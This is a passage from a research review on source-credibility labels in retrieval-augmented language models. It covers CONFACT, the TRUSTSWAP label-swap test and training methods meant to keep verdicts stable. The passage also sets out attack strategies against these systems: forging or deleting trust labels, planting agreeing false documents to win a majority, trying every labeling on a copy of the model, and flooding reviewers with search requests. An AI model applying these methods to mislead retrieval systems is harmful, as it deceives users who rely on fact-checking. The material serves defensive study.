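That second result seems odd because every invented article had a low source rating, so a filter should have left the model with only the real report. The label rule, which takes the lower of relevance and source rating, probably explains it. A real report from a reputable outlet that matched the question poorly would also get "low", and the filter would then remove the only true article. Pan and colleagues prefer labels to filters to avoid this kind of loss, since a model can still read a true report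 marked "low".

### Conflicting pages from the web

Machine-written falsehoods may not resemble what people find online. Ge and colleagues built their dataset, CONFACT, from the pages that Google returned for real fact-checked claims. The larger part has 611 yes-or-no questions for which GPT-4 identified pages supporting each answer. The smaller part has 287 questions for which people confirmed that the pages conflicted.

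The correct answer to 486 of the 611 questions is "no", so always answering "no" would be right 79.5% of the time. A majority vote among the passages did hardly better, at 79.9%. The researchers therefore also report macro-F1, which gives "yes" and "no" answers equal weight, and the majority vote scored only 46.0 on it.

They tried Media Bias/Fact Check ratings alone, with sites it doesn't cover left unrated, and the same ratings with the gaps filled by a language model's estimates. The results below are accuracy and macro-F1 for Llama-3.1 on the larger set.

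| Use of the ratings | Expert ratings | Expert and estimated ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Discard pages from low-rated sites | 71.5 / 66.3 | 67.1 / 62.3 |
| Add the rating to the relevance score | 67.8 / 62.8 | 70.1 / 65.0 |
| Put a description of the site in the prompt | 73.2 / 68.0 | 75.0 / 69.3 |

Without ratings, the same model got 71.4 and 66.1. Using expert ratings to discard pages left both scores almost unchanged. Only putting the descriptions in the prompt clearly raised them, by about two to four points. The paper reports a 10-point F1 improvement for Llama-3.1, but with the same prompt style, the largest gain on this set is 3.2 points. Asking the model to reason step by step, with no information about the sites, raised its scores to 77.6 and 68.5, so prompt style mattered about as much as the ratings.

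Adding expert ratings to the relevance score made the model worse, even though the ratings were correct. Ge and colleagues point out that a credible site may not have the passage that settles the claim, so ranking its pages higher can push out more useful evidence.

The filter with estimated ratings is the clearest example in these studies of accidental errors making a system less accurate than one without ratings. It scored 4.3 points lower than the plain system on the larger set and 5.6 points lower on the smaller one. Mistral lost about two points on the larger set, and Qwen-2 barely changed. Some of the loss may have come from the filter removing more pages, because the estimates covered more sites. The same estimates didn't hurt Llama-3.1 when they were added to the prompt as descriptions, with the pages still available.

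These gains are much smaller than those in the tests with planted articles, partly because there were fewer errors for labels to correct. Plain Llama-3.1 was already right 71.4% of the time on CONFACT, whereas Llama3-8B was right only 36.8% of the time with a false item in its prompt. By the break-even formula given earlier, the more accurate the plain system is, the more accurate the labels must be to help.

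Ge and colleagues also asked four language researchers to check ten claims each. The researchers' accuracy was 49.5% without information about the sites, 50.3% with expert ratings, and 48.5% with the mixed ratings. Ge and colleagues take this as a sign that generated ratings mislead people, but differences of one or two points in a sample this small can't support any conclusion.

### Newer tests with noisy scores

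Deng and colleagues found CrAM fairly stable with up to three false documents beside four true ones. But each of their documents was either a Wikipedia passage or an item written to mislead, so one score per document was enough. *ReliableRAG* criticizes CrAM for using such scores, which can miss a single false detail. This matters most for multi-step questions, where an early false fact can make the later steps wrong. Rating individual facts gave better results than existing methods on three sets of such questions with false information added.

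A rater can also get worse when the documents come from a new source. *BELIEFRAG* (2026) tests an estimator that judges whether the retrieved evidence is enough to answer a question. When the evidence came from a different source, the estimator's average AUC fell from 0.775 to 0.651. Rescaling the scores couldn't fully fix this, because the estimator had become worse at ranking the cases. The estimator doesn't rate credibility, but a credibility rater tuned on one collection of documents could easily have the same weakness.

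Other recent results are more encouraging, partly because of how the researchers set up their tests. *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li and Chen, 2026) describes a system that spreads user feedback on a few documents to others. The system gives similar trust scores to documents that share a source or support each other, and pushes apart the scores of documents that contradict each other. It then uses the scores to choose documents and to label them in the prompt. Li and Chen report that the system improves accuracy and stays robust when the feedback is sparse or partly wrong.

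But two of their three sets of questions had no information about sources, so they invented sources and never assigned true and false documents to the same one. A website that publishes both would make the task harder, because its true pages would also raise the scores of its false ones.

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon report that, in a collection of 120 health documents, their source values raised the share of relevant documents among the top five from 48% to 72%. But every false document in their tests had a correct label, so part of this improvement comes from how the tests were set up.

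### Why accidental errors look milder than forged ones

An accidental error usually affects one document while the labels on the others stay correct. In the bridge example, four documents are true and one is false. If each label has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the false document is marked "high" in one question out of five. But in 99.8% of those cases, at least one true document is also marked "high", so the labels still give some support to the right answer. The false document is the only one marked "high" if all five labels are wrong, which happens once in 3,125 questions (0.2⁵).

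An attacker can arrange that combination on purpose. A thousand questions of this kind have 5,000 labels, of which about 1,000 would be wrong by accident. On average, those accidental errors would swap all five labels on about one question in 3,000. An attacker who could choose which 1,000 labels to change could swap all five on 200 questions, or one in five.

Much of this protection comes from the true documents, so accidental labeling errors are more dangerous when there are fewer true documents. In the polluted news with one real report among four articles, the same 20% error rate would mean that in about 10% of questions, the only articles marked "high" are invented. The test with four true passages, in which CrAM lost only two to six points, is therefore lenient.

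Real labeling errors aren't independent, since one wrong rating for a website affects all of its pages. Such errors are closer to forgery than independent errors are, but they affect the questions a forger cares about only by chance.

A result by Li and Chen makes the importance of position precise. They prove a limit on how far a change in the feedback on one document can move another document's trust score. The limit shrinks by a factor q with every link between the two documents:

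q = (√κ − 1) / (√κ + 1)

Here κ is at least 1 and depends on how the documents are linked and which of them have feedback. If κ is 9, then q is 0.5 and the limit for a document three links away is one eighth of the limit for the document that received the feedback. In a large collection, a random mistake will usually be far from the documents that decide a particular answer. An attacker would put false feedback on those documents or their neighbours, and the effects of several false reports can add up.

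The AUC also shows how little of the problem these experiments cover. Correct scores have an AUC of 1, and the GPT-3.5 scores, which were meant to be accurate, reached 0.801. A label swap that ranks every false document above every true one has an AUC of 0.

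## What happens when labels are swapped and the text stays the same?

An accidental labeling error usually leaves the other labels on a question correct, and those labels can help protect the model from being misled. Su and colleagues removed that protection in TRUSTSWAP, which swaps every "high" and "low" label on a claim's evidence at once and leaves the text unchanged.

### The test and its rule

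The 1,584 claims come from three datasets. AVeriTeC supplies 984 real-world claims with web evidence, CONFACT supplies 400 claims whose sources often conflict, and SciFact supplies 200 scientific claims with research paper abstracts. The model receives each claim with several pieces of evidence, each showing its source's domain name and a trust label. It returns a verdict ("supports", "refutes" or "not enough information"), a confidence from 0 to 1, a yes or no on whether it needs more evidence, and a one-sentence reason. The system never carries out the extra search. It only records whether the model asks for one.

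The test covered five models. Two were the open models Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which have about 4 and 8 billion parameters and had no training in fact-checking. Two more were versions of these that Su and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning. The fifth was Veri-R1, a 3-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to check claims. None of the five was trained to weigh documents by their labels, so none is a credibility-aware model of the kind that Pan and colleagues built.

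Su and colleagues judge the outputs by the rule described earlier, that labels should affect the confidence and the request for more search but not the verdict, so the flip rate should be zero. They argue that a model loses nothing by keeping labels out of the verdict, because its other two outputs can reflect doubts about a source.

Not everyone would accept that rule. By the Bayesian calculation given earlier, a label that is right nine times out of ten should outweigh content that is only 80% convincing. If two clear texts contradict each other, a good reasoner who trusted the labels would change its verdict when the labels were swapped. Every flip breaks the rule, but it is a mistake only if the rule suits the system. A looser rule would let a system withhold its verdict when the sources are poor, so Su and colleagues report reversals separately from abstention flips.

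The effect of the swap depends on the labels that a claim starts with:

| Labels before the swap | AVeriTeC | CONFACT | SciFact | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some "high", no "low" | 700 | 197 | 200 | lowers trust |
| Some "low", no "high" | 158 | 36 | 0 | raises trust |
| Both "high" and "low" | 85 | 167 | 0 | reverses which sources look reliable |
| Neither | 41 | 0 | 0 | none |

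The swap resembles the bridge example, where the poisoned post ended up with the best label, only for the 252 claims (16% of the total) that have both labels. For most of the other claims, the swap makes good evidence look bad without making any other evidence look good.

### How often the verdict changed

The table gives the results for the main setting, AVeriTeC with a neutral prompt that explains the labels but gives no advice on using them. Su and colleagues chose this setting because it has the most answer pairs that reach the 0.7 confidence threshold, about 800. The last two columns give the average change in percentage points for only the claims on which the swap lowered trust.

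| Model | Flip rate | Reversals | Abstention flips | Confidence | Search requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.6% | 1.2% | 6.4% | −6.6 | +6.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 8.9% | 1.9% | 7.0% | −7.3 | +6.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.5% | 4.2% | 6.3% | −11.0 | +11.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 15.0% | 2.6% | 12.5% | −12.4 | +17.3 |
| Veri-R1 | 20.3% | 2.6% | 17.7% | −14.3 | +17.6 |

As the rule requires, the models became less confident and requested more searches for evidence when labels were lowered, and did the opposite when labels were raised. This held in 49 of 50 comparisons across the models, datasets and prompts. The exception was Veri-R1 on a group of only ten pairs.

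Swapping the labels should not have changed the verdict, but it sometimes did. Across all the datasets and both prompts, the flip rate ranged from 3.8% to 22.6% for the four Qwen3 models and from 15.8% to 50.0% for Veri-R1. These rates don't depend much on the confidence threshold. For the trained 4B model, the flip rate is 8.9% with a threshold of 0.7 and 7.3% with no threshold. Both rates correspond to about 72 changed verdicts per run, so almost every change involved a confident answer before or after the swap.

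Most of the changes were to or from "not enough information", including 78% of those made by the trained 4B model. Nearly three-quarters of that 78% were changes to "not enough information", and 95% of these happened where the swap lowered trust. When worse labels changed the model's answer, it usually withheld its verdict.

Reversals made up 13% to 40% of flips in the main setting. For the trained 4B model, about three-quarters of reversals were on claims with "high" labels and no "low" ones. Su and colleagues argue that weighing sources by reliability could not explain these reversals, since the swap lowers all the "high" sources together. That is true if every source starts at "high", but this group also includes claims with some "medium" or "unknown" sources. If a "high" source supports such a claim and a "medium" source refutes it, the swap leaves the "medium" source with the better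 label. Some of the reversals may therefore come from the model weighing sources in the ordinary way, which breaks the rule but isn't irrational.

CONFACT is the dataset of the three that most resembles an attack, because its sources conflict and 42% of its claims have both "high" and "low" labels. With the neutral prompt, the Qwen3 models changed only 4.4% to 6.7% of their verdicts on CONFACT, fewer than on AVeriTeC. But a larger share of the changed verdicts, between 37% and 63%, were reversed to the opposite verdict. So when documents disagree, a verdict that changes after a label swap seems more likely to be reversed.

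Su and colleagues tried two other label changes on the trained 4B model in the main setting. Lowering each "high" label to "medium" and each "medium" label to "low" changed 4.6% of confident verdicts. Replacing every label with "unknown" changed 7.9%, almost as many as the swap. Much of the swap's effect thus comes from losing "high" labels, and an attacker who could only delete labels would change nearly as many verdicts.

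### Two claims from the test

The paper's typical case is the claim that ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, removed thousands of gang members. The evidence is two figures from the agency's website, 5,396 and 5,872, both labelled "high". The trained 4B model outputs "supports" with a confidence of 0.95 and no request for more search. When both labels are swapped to "low", it outputs "not enough information" with a confidence between 0.3 and 0.5, depending on the training run, and a request for more evidence.

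Under the rule, the lower confidence and the search request are correct, but the change of verdict is not, because both figures are still in the thousands. A forger could use this behaviour to suppress a true verdict, but the user would then get no verdict and low confidence rather than a false verdict that looks certain.

The paper's other example is the John Lewis funeral claim described earlier. In one example, the model goes from a right verdict to no verdict. In the other, raising a single label changes a wrong verdict to a right one. Both count as flips, but the changed label doesn't produce a false verdict in either.

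### Why a prompt that states the rule increased flips

Su and colleagues repeated the test with a prompt that states their rule. It includes an explanation that a "high" source can be wrong and a "low" one right, and the instruction "Do not let the trust label flip the verdict." The flip rate was higher with this prompt than with the original in 14 of 15 comparisons. For the trained 4B model on AVeriTeC, it rose from 8.9% to 20.0%.

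Other instructions in the prompt explain most of the flips. The prompt instructs the model to request more search rather than give a definite verdict if all the evidence for or against a claim comes from low-trust sources, and to prefer "not enough information" when evidence is weak. When a claim has only "high" sources, the swap makes them all low-trust, so a model that follows these instructions will change its verdict and break the rule. Of the 20.0% of verdicts that flipped, 18.6 points were abstention flips.

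The reversals give a fairer idea of whether the models followed the rule:

| Model | AVeriTeC, neutral | AVeriTeC, rule stated | CONFACT, neutral | CONFACT, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.2% | 1.6% | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 1.9% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 2.6% | 2.3% | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| Veri-R1 | 2.6% | 6.0% | 2.2% | 7.3% |

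Both 8B models reversed fewer verdicts when the prompt stated the rule, on these two datasets and on SciFact. The 4B models hardly changed, and Veri-R1 got worse. The numbers are small, and the prompt also changes which answers are confident enough to count. Still, the results suggest that the instruction somewhat reduced reversals in the 8B models, and reversals are the kind of change that matters most under attack.

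Su and colleagues conclude that prompting alone is not enough. Their results support that, since reversals remained and the trained 4B model's accuracy fell from 61.7% to 57.1% on AVeriTeC and from 71.6% to 64.5% on CONFACT. But they didn't test a prompt that states the rule without the advice to hold back, so the rise in flips doesn't show that telling a model to ignore labels makes it follow them more.

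### Why training without a reward for labels increased flips

The reinforcement learning method was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each training claim, the model wrote eight answers, and a program scored each for correct format, correct verdict and citing the right evidence. Training made answers that scored above the average of the eight more likely and the others less likely. The score had no term for labels, and training lasted only 25 steps of 16 claims each.

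At 8B, this training raised the flip rate in all six combinations of dataset and prompt:

| Dataset and prompt | Flips, untrained | Flips, trained | Reversals, untrained | Reversals, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC, neutral | 10.5% | 15.0% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| AVeriTeC, rule stated | 15.8% | 22.6% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| SciFact, neutral | 6.2% | 12.7% | 3.1% | 1.9% |
| SciFact, rule stated | 7.2% | 10.4% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
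| CONFACT, neutral | 4.9% | 6.7% | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| CONFACT, rule stated | 10.2% | 14.1% | 2.5% | 1.7% |

Su and colleagues trained the model five times with different random seeds, and every run had a higher flip rate than the untrained model in every setting, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Reversals fell or stayed the same throughout, so the increase consists entirely of abstention flips.

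The shortcut from "low" labels to "refutes" verdicts mentioned earlier doesn't fit the main pattern well. A model could have learned it from the training data, where all the claims with other verdicts had only "high" sources. But such a model should turn more "supports" verdicts into "refutes" when its labels fall, which would count as reversals. The shortcut may still have played a part, because the paper doesn't give the direction of the 8B model's abstention flips.

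A more general tendency to abstain would be a better explanation. Su and colleagues raised the share of claims with the verdict "not enough information" from 14.5% of the training set to 30% of the examples shown in training. Afterwards, the 8B model gave that verdict on 26% of AVeriTeC claims, up from 16%. If a model abstains more readily, a slightly worse label is probably enough to make it abstain on more claims. Nobody has tested this explanation.

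The effect may also be specific to this training recipe. At 4B, the same procedure changed the flip rate by between −1.5 and +1.3 points. The two sizes also used different learning rates (the size of each training adjustment), because the 4B setting made training at 8B unstable. Veri-R1 had the highest flip rates, but Su and colleagues didn't test the model it was built from, so we can't tell what its training added. They also ran Veri-R1 with their own prompt format instead of the one it was made for.

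### Changed verdicts and wrong verdicts

A flip rate of 8.9% doesn't mean that swapped labels misled the model on 8.9% of claims. Su and colleagues also report how often the trained 4B model was right in the main setting, separately for each correct verdict:

| Correct verdict | Original labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Supports | 49.2% | 45.2% |
| Refutes | 69.7% | 69.6% |
| Not enough information | 66.2% | 68.5% |

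Swapping the labels lowered the model's accuracy by four points on true claims, left it unchanged on false ones, and raised it by about two points on claims that the evidence couldn't settle. Overall accuracy with the original labels was 61.7%, and any mix of the three classes consistent with that figure would put the overall change between a loss of 1.6 points and a gain of 0.6. The swap changed about 72 verdicts in each run of 984 claims, but it corrected nearly as many errors as it introduced.

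That is reassuring about this swap, but not about forged labels in general. TRUSTSWAP's evidence includes no document written to support a chosen wrong answer, and the swap changes labels the same way for every claim, whether that helps or harms the verdict. An attacker would change labels only where that produced the verdict they wanted. Three sources with four possible labels each can be labelled in 4³ = 64 ways, and TRUSTSWAP tries one of them. An attacker with a copy of the model could try them all and keep the most damaging.

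Some claims would make easy targets, since 29 of the 984 flipped in at least four of the 4B model's five training runs. These 29 include 5 of the 85 claims with both "high" and "low" labels (6%) and 19 of the 700 with "high" labels and no "low" ones (3%). The numbers are small, but the difference is in the same direction as in the CONFACT results. Of the 29 claims, 24 flipped mainly through abstention and 5 mainly through reversal.

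TRUSTSWAP also lacks the comparison needed to calculate extra harm. Su and colleagues ran the trained 4B model with every label set to "unknown", which is close to running a plain model without labels, but they report only how many verdicts changed in that condition, not how many were correct. They report no accuracy on swapped evidence for the 8B models, which had higher flip rates.

### Tuned and untuned twins with a misplaced tag

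The closest thing to a direct comparison uses multiple-choice questions without documents. In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) trained models on 8,000 questions from CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday knowledge. In the training data, the correct option always carried the tag "(Reward: 5)" and the others "(Reward: 0)". They also trained a second copy of each model on the same task without tags. At test time, they moved the "5" to a random wrong option and counted how often the model chose it.

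| Model | Trained with tags, follows misplaced tag | Trained without tags, follows misplaced tag | Trained with tags, correct when tags are removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.0% | 16.4% | about 78% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100.0% | 12.7% | about 78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100.0% | 12.3% | about 72% |

The first two columns give the two quantities in the formula for extra harm, treating a misplaced tag as a forged label. They differ by 81 to 88 points. In other runs, the models trained without tags followed the misplaced tag between 8.7% and 32.0% of the time, which would still leave a difference of at least 65 points.

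The last column averages four tagged copies of each model, each trained with a different tag word. With the tags removed, the copies scored just 2 to 8 points below the untagged models, so a developer who tested them only without tags would see little sign of the problem. The tag didn't need a meaningful name, since copies trained with "Temperature" or the nonsense word "Florp" followed their tags as closely as copies trained with "Reward".

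The Qwen3 model also followed tags it had never seen. When Jia and Wu labeled a wrong option "Quality: High" and the others "Quality: Low", it chose the wrong option 80.0% of the time. Telling the model to ignore the tag only reduced how often it followed a misplaced one from 296 to 291 out of 300 questions. The untagged copy answered 78% correctly under the same instruction. Both tests used a single training run, and the second tried only one wording of the instruction.

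Models depended more on the tag when it had been more reliable in training. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Qwen3 followed a misplaced tag 94.6% of the time if the tag had always been right in training, but 5.3% of the time if it had been right half of the time. On mathematics questions from GSM8K, dependence reached its halfway point when the tag was right in about 86% to 94% of training examples. Models trained with the half-reliable tag scored 81% to 87% on those questions without the tag. The break-even condition from earlier would predict something similar, since a model should follow a label once the label is more reliable than the model's own judgement. Jia and Wu suggest instead that following the tag may be an easier rule to learn, but they didn't test this.

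If the pattern holds for documents, imperfect training labels might partly protect a credibility-aware model. Pan and colleagues' training labels came from a search program that made mistakes, so their models may depend on labels less than these did. But a few perfectly tagged examples were enough to cause some dependence. When 61 of 6,000 training questions carried tags, Gemma answered 47.8% of questions correctly with a misplaced tag, compared with 81.5% for a model trained without tags. The two figures come from test sets of different sizes.

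The GSM8K results also undermine the accuracy formula's assumption that learning to follow labels leaves a model's other abilities intact. After training with a perfectly reliable tag, models scored only 32% to 41% on these questions when the tag was absent. This didn't happen on CommonsenseQA or ARC-Challenge, and Jia and Wu can't say why, because the experiments also differed in their prompts and training settings. If a credibility-aware system had the same problem, removing suspicious labels might not restore it to a plain model's accuracy.

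This is a poor substitute for a test on retrieved documents because the tag is attached to the answer itself, so the model can follow it without judging any evidence. A credibility label is attached to a text that may or may not contain the answer. The tag was also never wrong during training, and the model had to output only a letter, without any reasoning, whereas CAG's training has the model explain how the text and the label bear on each other.

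The size of the gap also depends on which plain model is used for comparison. Another Qwen3 model, trained on general instructions with no tagged questions, followed the misplaced tag 59.7% of the time. The tagged copy followed it about 37 percentage points more often than that model, compared with 81 points more often than the plain model in the table. Jia and Wu think that practising the questions without tags may teach a model to disregard tags, in which case the low figures in the table come from an unusually resistant plain model. They didn't measure how often the original models chose the tagged answer before any of this training.

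### Forged labels on retrieved documents

No published experiment appears to have given forged labels to both a credibility-aware retrieval model and an otherwise identical model without credibility awareness. Neither Deng and colleagues nor Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon ran such a test. *ReliableRAG* either gave true documents a fixed score of 10 and false ones a fixed score of 1, or used an evaluator's scores. *Utility Under Attack* (2026), a study of false entries planted in the stored memory of AI agents, assumes that trust labels are correct and excludes attackers who obtain a higher label.

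Results from one related system suggest that a forged label might sometimes have no effect. In *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), a language model forecasts events from news articles, some of which an attacker has planted. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same planted articles shifted the forecast by 0.215 when attributed to major news agencies, 0.212 when attributed to obscure websites, and 0.214 when attributed to the outlets that appeared most often in the collection. The shift came from the text, and changing the named publisher made almost no difference. However, a publisher's name is a weaker cue than an explicit rating, and this model was not trained to use either.

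Pan and colleagues have already built most of what a direct test needs. They have released their code, benchmark and models, and CAG-7B has a control model to compare it with. In their polluted news questions, the invented articles support a wrong option. A researcher could swap the source ratings, run both models and count how often each chose the wrong option. With 480 questions, a difference of more than about six percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance. Only CAG-7B learned from written explanations, so separating the effect of the labels from that of the reasoning would require a third model, trained on explanations that never mention credibility.

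## Can a model use labels without letting them decide the answer?

A model could use a label to decide how confident to be, or whether to look for more evidence, and still take its answer from the documents alone. Su and colleagues tried to train fact-checking models to do this and partly succeeded. Other researchers used labels only to break ties, or replaced outside labels with scores calculated from the documents. These designs make forging labels less useful, but they also lose some of the benefit of correct labels.

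### Training on both versions of the labels

Su and colleagues' method, trust-swap augmentation, keeps the reinforcement learning procedure described earlier but changes the training data. Each claim whose evidence has a "high" or "low" label appears twice, once with the original labels and once with "high" and "low" exchanged. Both versions have the same correct verdict. The model writes eight answers to each version, and training compares each answer only with the average for its own version.

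In the original training data, "low" labels are linked to "refutes" verdicts. The swapped copies break this link because every set of "high" labels now also appears as a set of "low" labels with the same verdict. A model that outputs "refutes" whenever it receives a "low" label now loses reward on the swapped copies of true claims.

The reward still doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence or its request for more search, so training doesn't directly push the model to change how labels affect them. Labels already affected both as intended before training.

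Keeping the two versions in separate groups also makes training reinforce correct answers more strongly where the labels cause more errors. Suppose a correct verdict scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and the model gets six of eight answers right with the original labels but only two of eight with the swapped ones. The group averages are then 0.75 and 0.25, so a correct answer beats its average by 0.25 with the original labels and by 0.75 with the swapped ones. If all sixteen answers shared one average, training would reinforce correct answers equally in both versions.

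The table shows the flip rates for the 4-billion-parameter model, where "standard" means the same training without swapped copies.

| Dataset and prompt | Untrained | Standard training | Trust-swap augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC, neutral | 7.6% | 8.9% | 7.8% |
| AVeriTeC, rule stated | 19.3% | 20.0% | 18.5% |
| SciFact, neutral | 4.1% | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| SciFact, rule stated | 9.6% | 10.1% | 10.5% |
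| CONFACT, neutral | 5.9% | 4.4% | 2.9% |
| CONFACT, rule stated | 8.5% | 8.2% | 6.6% |

Compared with standard training, the method cut flips by 7% to 35% in relative terms on AVeriTeC and CONFACT. The changes on SciFact were small enough to be chance. Accuracy with the original labels was 0.2 to 1.2 points higher in all six settings. The results were less favorable when compared with the untrained model, since on AVeriTeC with the neutral prompt the method did little more than undo the increase in flips that standard training had caused. It halved the untrained model's flip rate only on CONFACT with the neutral prompt.

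The whole improvement in the main setting (AVeriTeC with the neutral prompt) came from abstention flips, which fell from 7.0% to 5.9% of confident pairs. When "high" labels became "low", the model more often kept its verdict and lowered its confidence instead, as intended. But reversals stayed at 1.9%, and none of the training methods in the paper significantly reduced them. Among claims with both "high" and "low" labels, where a swap changes which source looks more reliable, the flip rate fell by only 0.12 points.

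Trust-swap augmentation also did little for the claims easiest for an attacker to target. Of the 29 claims that flipped most often after standard training, 23 still flipped in all three runs with the augmentation, and the other six flipped in one or two. Similar claims in the training data may have taught the model little, because when all eight answers to a version are wrong, none of them scores above the average. Swapped labels still lowered accuracy on true claims by 3.5 points, compared with 4.0 after standard training.

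The model learned more than how to handle one particular swap. When Su and colleagues replaced every label with "unknown", a change absent from its training, its flip rate was 6.5%, compared with 7.9% after standard training. When they lowered every label by one level, its flip rate was 4.0%, compared with 4.6% after standard training, a difference that could be chance.

At 8 billion parameters, the method had no detectable effect in any setting. In the main setting, the flip rate was 14.7% with the method and 15.0% without it, while reversals rose by 0.4 points. The larger model trained with a learning rate four times smaller, which may have weakened the signal from the swapped copies, but this explanation is untested. At the original learning rate, training was unstable, and the flip rate was 27.0% with the method, compared with 16.6% for standard training. It's unclear whether the method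 fails at larger scales or just needs a better training setup. The 4B results are also tentative, since they come from three training runs and the researchers didn't correct for multiple comparisons.

### Rewarding the desired behaviour directly

Su and colleagues also tried rewarding the desired behaviour. Their consistency reward gives a bonus when the verdicts on both versions of a claim are correct and a penalty when they differ. It adds nothing if the verdicts match but are wrong, so the model can't get the bonus by answering "not enough information" every time.

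On its own, this reward didn't reduce flips in the main setting at any of the three strengths tested, but on CONFACT with the neutral prompt it reduced them by about one point at two of the strengths. It used the same number of answers as trust-swap augmentation but put all sixteen in one group. Splitting them into two groups, with the reward at its highest strength, lowered the flip rate by 2.4 points, which supports the idea that separate groups matter.

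Another set of rewards encouraged trust-appropriate behaviour, meaning confidence and search requests that follow the labels, confidence that matches accuracy, and a verdict that agrees with a separate model trained to judge whether one text supports or contradicts another. The flip rate in the main setting changed by +0.8 points, or by −0.1 when the researchers added a reward for abstaining on weak evidence. Neither change was distinguishable from zero. None of these rewards used the swapped labels, so the model could earn them without giving the same verdict under both sets of labels. The rewards seemed to work in early trials with a single training run, but the effect disappeared over five runs.

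Combining the consistency reward with trust-swap augmentation produced the largest reduction in the main setting, 1.6 points. But it also made the model less likely to request more search when labels fell, and when every label dropped by one level, the flip rate was about one point higher than with trust-swap augmentation alone. The extra reward seems to have taught the model more about the swap itself than about labels in general.

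### Hiding the labels until the verdict is fixed

Su and colleagues suggest a stricter design for future work, in which the labels never reach the step that produces the verdict, so changing a label could not change the verdict. A developer could ask the model for a verdict without labels, then add the labels and ask only how confident it is and whether to search further.

Correct labels couldn't improve the verdict under this design either. In the tests with planted news items described earlier, putting correct scores in the prompt raised Llama3-8B's accuracy by almost 17 points, and this design would lose that gain. To the extent that trust-swap augmentation works, it also prevents correct labels from helping. The loss is greatest when two clear texts contradict each other and only their sources suggest which one to believe.

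Forged labels could still do harm through the model's other outputs. One test swapped the labels on the 700 AVeriTeC claims that had "high" labels and no "low" ones. With the prompt that states the rule, the untrained 8B model then requested searches for about 515 more claims, an increase of 73.6 percentage points. If each request starts another search or goes to a human reviewer, a forger could overload the system without changing any verdicts. If the system publishes only answers above a certain confidence, lowering the labels could stop it from publishing a correct answer.

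### Using labels only to break ties

For lists of up to about 20 documents, Shen and colleagues use reliability only to break ties. Their system asks the model to answer from each document separately and drops any document that produces "I don't know". A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. As in the sampling version described earlier, the system keeps only the largest group of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. If groups tie for largest, it picks the one with the higher-ranked documents.

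In the bridge example, the four documents that give 1931 form the largest group, so the system would drop the poisoned blog post even after a full label swap. If two documents supported each answer, the ranking would decide between them, and an attacker who controlled the ranking could choose the answer.

The researchers prove that if the contradiction checker makes no mistakes, the system selects exactly the honest documents as long as fewer than half of all the documents are malicious. If the checker sometimes errs, their guarantee covers attacks on up to a fifth of the documents, and the chance of selecting a malicious one approaches zero as the list grows. The guarantee also requires honest documents to agree with one another most of the time, but pages on a disputed subject may not. Their checker is right about 91% of the time on ordinary test pairs but only 70% on deliberately difficult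 ones, so an attacker might be able to word a false answer to avoid detection.

They tested the system with one malicious document among ten. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions:

| System | No attack | Malicious document ranked first | Malicious document ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| Largest consistent group | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |

The defence barely reduced performance when there was no attack. With the defence in place, moving the malicious document from last to first lowered accuracy by 5.8 points, which gives a rough idea of how much an attacker would gain by forging a rank. The document's position in the prompt may account for some of the drop.

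An attacker now has to control many of the documents as well as their labels, unless the honest documents disagree with each other. But if labels only break ties, they can't help a correct minority prevail over a false majority. In Pan and colleagues' polluted news questions, up to three of four articles were false. If those three agreed, the system would select them and discard the real report, however good its rating.

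### Estimating credibility from agreement

CrEst, the method of Adila and colleagues, scores documents without outside labels, giving a document a high score if its meaning is close to that of the other retrieved documents. With Mistral-7B, writing these scores into the prompt raised accuracy from 43.0% to 50.0% on HotpotQA, whose questions require several documents, and from 60.3% to 63.5% on PopQA, a set of factual questions. Gemma-7B improved more on PopQA, from 48.8% to 70.3%, but fell from 26.6% to 22.6% on HotpotQA.

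To test CrEst under heavy noise, Adila and colleagues corrupted 20% to 80% of the PopQA documents that contained the correct answer, replacing that answer with another word of the same category. CrEst stayed more accurate than InstructRAG, which has the model reason about each document's relevance. The advantage was modest on two Mistral models and large on Gemma-7B.

However, CrEst also became less accurate as noise increased. When noise was low, documents with the correct answer were much closer in meaning to one another than corrupted ones were. As more documents were corrupted, this difference shrank, and the scores became less useful for telling the two groups apart.

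CrEst is weakest when most of the documents are false. Adila and colleagues consider such cases rare, citing a 2016 study of information retrieval, but an attacker can create them. PopQA supplies five documents per question, so three false documents that agree are enough for a majority. A language model can write them quickly, although the attacker still has to get all three retrieved. CrEst does not depend on a reputation list, but this also means it cannot prefer one accurate report from a reputable source over several copies of a rumour.

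Hwang and colleagues also rely on agreement, but measure it across many questions for each source. They argue that reputation labels don't help with obscure sources and may not reflect how accurate a source is. They also object to scores based on a language model's own knowledge, because retrieval is meant to supply knowledge the model lacks.

Their method has to solve a circular problem. As *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) explains, finding the true answers depends on knowing which sources are reliable, and rating the sources depends on knowing which answers are true. Many methods, including this one, therefore alternate between the two. The survey gives an example with three sources and six questions:

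| Question | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Virginia | Virginia | Maryland |
| 2 | Illinois | Kentucky | Kentucky |
| 3 | Delhi | Porbandar | Mumbai |
| 4 | Texas | Massachusetts | Massachusetts |
| 5 | Kenya | Hawaii | Kenya |
| 6 | Georgia | New York | New York |

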